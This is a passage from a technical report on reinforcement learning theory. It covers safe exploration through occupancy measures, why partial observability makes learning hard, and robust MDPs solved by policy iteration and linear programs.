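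All these bounds let the learner try any pair at will. A learner that has to explore by acting can still work with occupancy measures. Zuo and Stradi analyse a method that optimises over the occupancy measures of every transition model consistent with the data so far. If the data confine each transition probability to an interval [l, u], the unknowns become q(s,a,s′), the occupancy of each transition, and the conditions are linear:

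l Σ q(s,a,x) ≤ q(s,a,s′) ≤ u Σ q(s,a,x), summed over next states x.

For 20 states and 4 actions, this enlarges the program from 80 unknowns to 1,600, but it lets the learner respect cost limits while exploring. If the method starts from a policy known to be safe by a margin d, it earns less reward than the best safe policy by a total on the order of √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) over T episodes, where ρ is the largest margin any policy achieves. Provably, no safe method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

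### Hidden states cannot be counted

Partial observability makes learning much harder, because η is defined over states and the records contain only observations. Suppose an agent collects data in the original blind alternation example by choosing each action with a coin flip. Each action earns a reward of 1 in half of its trials, and the observation never changes. Counting these records as if observations were states gives a model with one state, in which every policy earns 0.5, but an agent that always plays a1 actually earns 0.05.

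Policy gradients have an advantage here because ROSA needs the transition probabilities and the observation kernel β for all hidden states, while the sampled policy gradient needs only observations, actions and rewards. The sampled gradient is therefore correct even though the agent never learns the state, but it still leads to the same local optima.

One can try to learn these quantities, and a 2022 result by Qinghua Liu and colleagues gives a condition under which a reasonable number of samples is enough. In this report's notation, the rows of β must be linearly independent, with some margin, so that different mixtures of states give different distributions of observations. This requires at least as many observations as states. ROSA's polynomial constraints are simplest if the columns of β are independent, which requires at most as many observations as states. Both conditions hold only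 if β is square and invertible, which rules out mazes where several cells look alike. A sequence of observations can sometimes distinguish states that a single observation cannot.

Without such a condition, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially. For example, a lock might open only after one particular sequence of 30 binary choices and give no sign of progress. The hidden state records whether the sequence is correct so far. A learner has to try about half a billion of the 2³⁰ sequences on average, but would need only a few dozen attempts if it could see the state.

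### Planning for the worst plausible model

If a model comes from limited data, a planner can allow for its errors. A robust MDP replaces each list of transition probabilities by a set U(s,a) of plausible lists and maximises the reward under the worst of them. In the usual version, called state-action rectangular, the worst case is chosen separately for every pair, and the optimal values satisfy

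V(s) = maxₐ min [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ], with the minimum over p in U(s,a).

In the leaving example at γ = 0.9999, 10,000 tries without a departure are compatible with p = 0.0003 at the 95% level. The robust value is then R = 0.25, compared with 1 under the estimated model and a true value of 0.5. Robust planning does not reduce the number of samples needed, but it stops the planner from relying on what the data cannot support.

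Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, study sets that allow each transition probability to differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. The problem becomes an ordinary game if each corner of such a set is treated as an opponent's move, but with 20 possible next states a set can have 184,756 corners. Sorting the next states by value and shifting as much probability as possible from the best to the worst finds the worst case without listing the corners. They prove that policy iteration with this step is strongly polynomial for a fixed γ.

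A linear program is harder to obtain for the robust version. The ordinary value program requires V(s) to be at least the value of every action. The robust version requires V(s) to be at least each action's minimum value over the transition probabilities p, which is true if V(s) is at least the action's value under some p. The solver would therefore have to choose p and V together, and their product makes the problem non-convex.

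*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) gets round this by writing a whole run of robust policy iteration as one linear program. Each iteration has its own copy of the values and the policy. Linear programming duality turns every inner minimum into linear constraints, and the objective gives earlier iterations far larger weights, so the solver settles them first. The last copy contains the exact robust values and all the optimal policies.

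The number of copies is about mT, where T is the smallest integer with γ^T < (1−γ)/2. T is 29 at γ = 0.9 and 99,030 at γ = 0.9999. For 20 states, 4 actions and an interval for each transition probability, the bound on the number of unknowns is about 36 million at γ = 0.9 and 120 billion at γ = 0.9999. In practice one would run robust policy iteration directly.

The result's importance is theoretical. For a fixed γ the program has polynomial size, so the strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs that appeared a month later also solves every robust MDP of this kind, as long as linear constraints describe its sets.

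If γ is part of the input, the program no longer has polynomial size, because T grows roughly like the effective horizon. Zhong and Ye point out that an exact polynomial-size program that can be constructed in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, two-player graph games whose complexity had been open for decades. That was a strong reason to doubt that such a program exists. It has been much weaker since November 2026, because parity games can be translated into perfect-information stochastic games, which now have a polynomial-time algorithm.

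Rectangular sets are pessimistic, since estimation errors rarely take their worst values at every state-action pair at once. A less pessimistic model links the errors of the different actions in a state. For this model, Zhong and Ye show that the optimal value and the unique optimal policy can be irrational even if all the data are rational, in which case no linear program with rational coefficients can return them exactly.
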